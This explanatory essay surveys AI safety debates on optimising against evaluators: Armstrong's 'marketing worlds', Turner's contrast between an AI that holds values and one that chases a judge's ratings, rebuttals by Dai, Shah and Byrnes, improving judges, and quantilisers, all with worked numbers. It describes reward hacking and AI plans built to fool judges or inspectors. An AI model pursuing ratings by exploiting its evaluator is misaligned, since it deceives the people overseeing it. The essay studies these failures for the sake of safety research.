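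Additional checks don't solve this problem. If designers filter the worlds with a summary score, an automated test, and then a brief inspection by a person, the search will favour worlds that score well, pass the test, and look good to the person.

Armstrong's remedy is to search less. In an example from the discussion of his argument, one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a trap, meaning a siren or marketing world. A search through 10¹¹⁰ random worlds would find about ten billion acceptable ones and have a one in ten billion chance of including a trap. A search through 10¹³⁰ would find about ten billion traps, which would get the highest ratings. Armstrong also suggests limiting the search to realistic choices. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions about the future give about 33 million possible worlds, so few that they are unlikely to include a marketing world. This works only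 if none of the decisions involves switching on an AI that tries to impress the inspectors.

The remedy assumes that acceptable worlds are much more common than traps. One reader objected that Armstrong hadn't shown this, and that lowering the standard on one measure doesn't make a world better in other ways. If traps were as common as acceptable worlds, a search wide enough to find one kind would probably find the other too.

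### An AI that holds the values itself

Turner would instead build an AI like the first child. People could use a judge's ratings in training to make the AI care about diamonds, but the finished AI would aim for diamonds rather than high ratings.

In Turner's example, the first child is at school, where his friends are talking about a video game. The boy predicts that if he stays, he will daydream about the game in his maths class and learn less. He cares about learning, so he makes an excuse and leaves. He never searches for the plan that he would rate most highly. Turner thinks people rarely search this way, and says that he usually considers at most three plans himself.

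He also claims that a thoughtful agent of this kind would try not to deceive its own evaluations. An AI that cares about diamonds ends up with fewer of them if it is fooled by a plan that only looks good, so it has a reason to avoid searches that are likely to turn up such plans and to check its own judgement for errors. An AI that cares only about ratings has a reason to look for such plans, because it gets a high rating by fooling the judge.

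According to Turner, this makes the AI's values less fragile than a judge. He imagines having an impulse that controls all his decisions when he sees one particular QR code but otherwise does nothing. His life would probably turn out much the same. But a judge that greatly overrates a single plan can ruin the outcome if the AI searches widely enough to find that plan.

Turner admits that the first child can still make terrible mistakes. The child might read some popular neuroscience and then ask a friend to operate on his brain to make him more hard-working. Other people could also set out to deceive him. The difference is that he isn't looking for ways to be deceived.

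Dai thought this might not be enough protection. People already have values and search only a little, yet they fall for scams, join cults and invent crazy ideologies. Turner answered that in most of these cases someone else is trying to fool them. Dai replied that many of the ideologies come from people honestly trying to answer hard questions, and Turner conceded that dangerous thoughts might be more common than he had assumed. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such thoughts as often as a society does.

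Dai also worried that an AI searching less would lose to a rival that searched as hard as it could. Turner thinks the rival would be at a disadvantage because it would have to spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search.

### Where the conflict goes

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that an AI with the right values wouldn't have Turner's problem, but asked how anyone would give it those values. The mother might instead end up with a child who values difficult challenges, so he would enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse grades. Similarly, people who wanted an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for making pictures of diamonds, and it would go on making pictures. Or they might reward it for thinking about pretty, transparent rocks, and it might fill the universe with clear quartz. An AI that plans well for the wrong values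 is as dangerous as one that exploits a judge, and its own reasoning wouldn't lead it to correct the mistake.

On Shah's view, people would therefore still need capable overseers. The mistake happens in training, when somebody rewards the wrong thing, and debate, iterated amplification and tools for examining an AI's internal workings could help people notice it. Shah expects most near-future AI systems to have direct goals even if developers train them with such methods. Turner agreed that debate and amplification would produce systems with direct goals, so the two disagree less about which systems people will build than about which research will make them safe.

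One of Turner's defenders argued that aiming an AI at a verdict adds a second way to fail. Designers have to make the AI care about the verdict and make the verdict impossible to exploit. If they make it care about diamonds instead, they have only the first problem. Shah replied that both problems come from the difficulty of evaluating an AI's plans accurately. Without accurate evaluation, trainers will sometimes reward the wrong motives, but if they have it, they already have a robust judge.

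Shah called this argument very loose and objected that an 80% solution to the evaluation problem might be enough to instil good values, while an AI that seeks verdicts needs a judge that is more than 99% right. The dispute largely depends on this difference in required accuracy. Holding values is much safer if small mistakes in training produce slightly wrong values that lead to nearly the same behaviour, as in Turner's QR code example, but not if they produce an AI that wants quartz. Neither side had measurements, and after a long exchange the defender still preferred Turner's design on balance but agreed that its superiority wasn't obvious.

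Judging by verdicts also has an advantage for indirect normativity, because it can leave questions of value open. Trainers who instil values must decide whether to reward, say, diamonds or sapphires. A judge can instead return the verdict that the answer isn't known yet, and that the best plan for now is one that helps to find it.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, thought that the AI in Turner's design seems free of conflict only because the description leaves out the programmer. Suppose a programmer wants diamonds and builds an AI that values diamonds as the AI understands them. If its understanding differs from the programmer's, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant way of making diamonds, and the programmer will consider it an exploit. The same thing happens if the AI relies on a separate judge whose understanding is wrong.

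Byrnes's point about the conflict is convincing, but it doesn't make the two designs equally risky. An AI with slightly wrong values has no particular reason to widen the gap between its values and the programmer's, whereas Turner's second child gains by looking for his mother's mistakes. Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real objection was to simple, unchanging judges facing an extremely wide search. After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and clarified that he was criticizing agents whose main or only aim is the verdict.

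### A judge that improves along with the AI

As Shah pointed out, a judge only has to withstand the plans that the AI can find, not every possible plan. In iterated amplification, for example, the current model's help should make the judge more capable than the next model. The judge can also spend longer on a plan than the AI spent inventing it. If checking a plan is easier than producing one, and people strengthen the judge before each increase in the AI's ability, the judge might stay ahead indefinitely.

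Turner argues that checking a plan is easier than writing one only when the author isn't trying to exploit the checker. If the author cares only about the grade and knows how an equally clever checker grades, an honest plan probably won't be the author's best choice. Turner sees no reason for this to change as both become more intelligent.

To keep the total risk low over many generations, a judge has to improve faster than the AI it evaluates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge disastrously overrates one plan in a billion, and the AI tries a million plans at random. The chance that the AI finds such a plan is about 1 in 1,000. If each new generation of the judge makes a tenth as many errors while the AI tries ten times as many plans, the risk stays at 1 in 1,000 per generation and reaches about 10% over a hundred generations. An AI that understood the judge would be more likely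 to find an overrated plan than one searching at random.

Dai compared the situation to that of charitable funders, who receive many proposals written to please them. Funders recognise the danger and make their evaluation harder to manipulate, rather than concluding that making grants is hopeless. Turner agreed that this is sensible in a world that already contains people who want money and status, but thought that nobody designing a charity from scratch would fill it with applicants who cared only about the funders' opinion.

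The experiments with reward models don't settle whether any judge can withstand strong search, because most kept the judge fixed while the language model trained against it. Retraining the judge on fresh feedback is closer to having a judge that improves, but it only slowed the decline in performance.

### Searching less hard

Jessica Taylor, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a more exact form of Armstrong's advice to search less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises her work on quantilisers, agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of their options instead of taking the single best.

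A quantiliser starts from a base distribution, γ, which gives each action a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. The designer chooses a share q, for example 10%. The quantiliser ranks the actions by the judge's score, keeps the highest-scoring ones until their probabilities add up to q, and draws one of these at random in proportion to γ. With q at 100% it imitates the person, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches an ordinary maximiser.

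The guarantee comes from the fact that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. For any cost c(a) that is never negative,

expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × Σ_a γ(a) × c(a)

The sum on the right is the expected harm from drawing an action from γ. On average, a 10% quantiliser therefore causes at most 10 times as much harm as the base distribution, and a 1% quantiliser at most 100 times as much. The designer doesn't need to know what the harm is or which actions cause it, and the bound holds however wrong the judge's scores are. According to MIRI, quantilising is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way.

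Suppose the vault's owner has a record of 10,000 plans that security managers might propose, all equally likely. The judge rates 9,999 of them correctly, and the values of those plans are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last plan replaces the diamond with a fake. Its value is -100, but the judge ranks it first.

| Share kept (q) | Plans in the draw | Chance of the disastrous plan | Expected harm | Expected value minus harm |
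| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 100 | 1% | 1 | About 0 |
| 0.01% | 1 | 100% | 100 | −100 |

Moderate selection is much better than imitation here, and maximising is catastrophic. The ideal share is about 14%, but the owner could calculate it only if she knew how many disastrous plans there were and how bad they would be.

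*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has a similar result for an agent whose reward signal is false in some states. In the simplest case that *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) considers, the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. The best guarantee comes from

δ = 1 − √(share of states that are corrupt)

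If 1% of the states are corrupt, the threshold is 0.9. If the true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, about a tenth of all states pass, and at most about a tenth of those are corrupt. The agent then has at least a 90% chance of settling in a state that is as good as it looks. Here too, the designer has to know roughly how much of the signal is false.

Quantilising also prevents the failure that Kwa and colleagues found in the KL penalty. The penalty let a model make answers with gigantic scores 10,000 times as likely, whereas a 10% quantiliser could make them at most ten times as likely. Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit. An answer can win only if it appears among the n samples, so its chance of winning is at most n times its chance of appearing in a single draw.

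All these limits are multiples of the harm that the base distribution would do, so they are only useful if the base distribution is safe. Human behaviour is a natural choice, because people rarely stumble into elaborate deceptions. MIRI gives the example of an AI asked to reduce cancer, which could do so by giving people some other fatal illness first. If that action is very improbable under the base distribution, the quantiliser is unlikely to choose it. The same applies to building a maximiser and handing the work over to it, which might otherwise be an easy way for a cautious agent to get a high score.

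But this safety limits what the AI can achieve. To find a plan that only one person in a million would think of, the quantiliser needs a q of about one in a million, and at that q it may do a million times as much harm as a typical person. If the base distribution includes even a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the bound allows the quantiliser to cause one with certainty. Turner doubts that a uniform distribution over all plans has any safe threshold. Most random plans do nothing useful, and those that produce a great many diamonds might mostly do so by building a dangerous AI.

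MIRI adds that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games, and when the actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition also weakens the bound. If an agent quantilises each of ten successive decisions at 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising the whole sequence once reduces the factor to ten, but the designer then needs a base distribution that is safe for entire plans, not just single steps.
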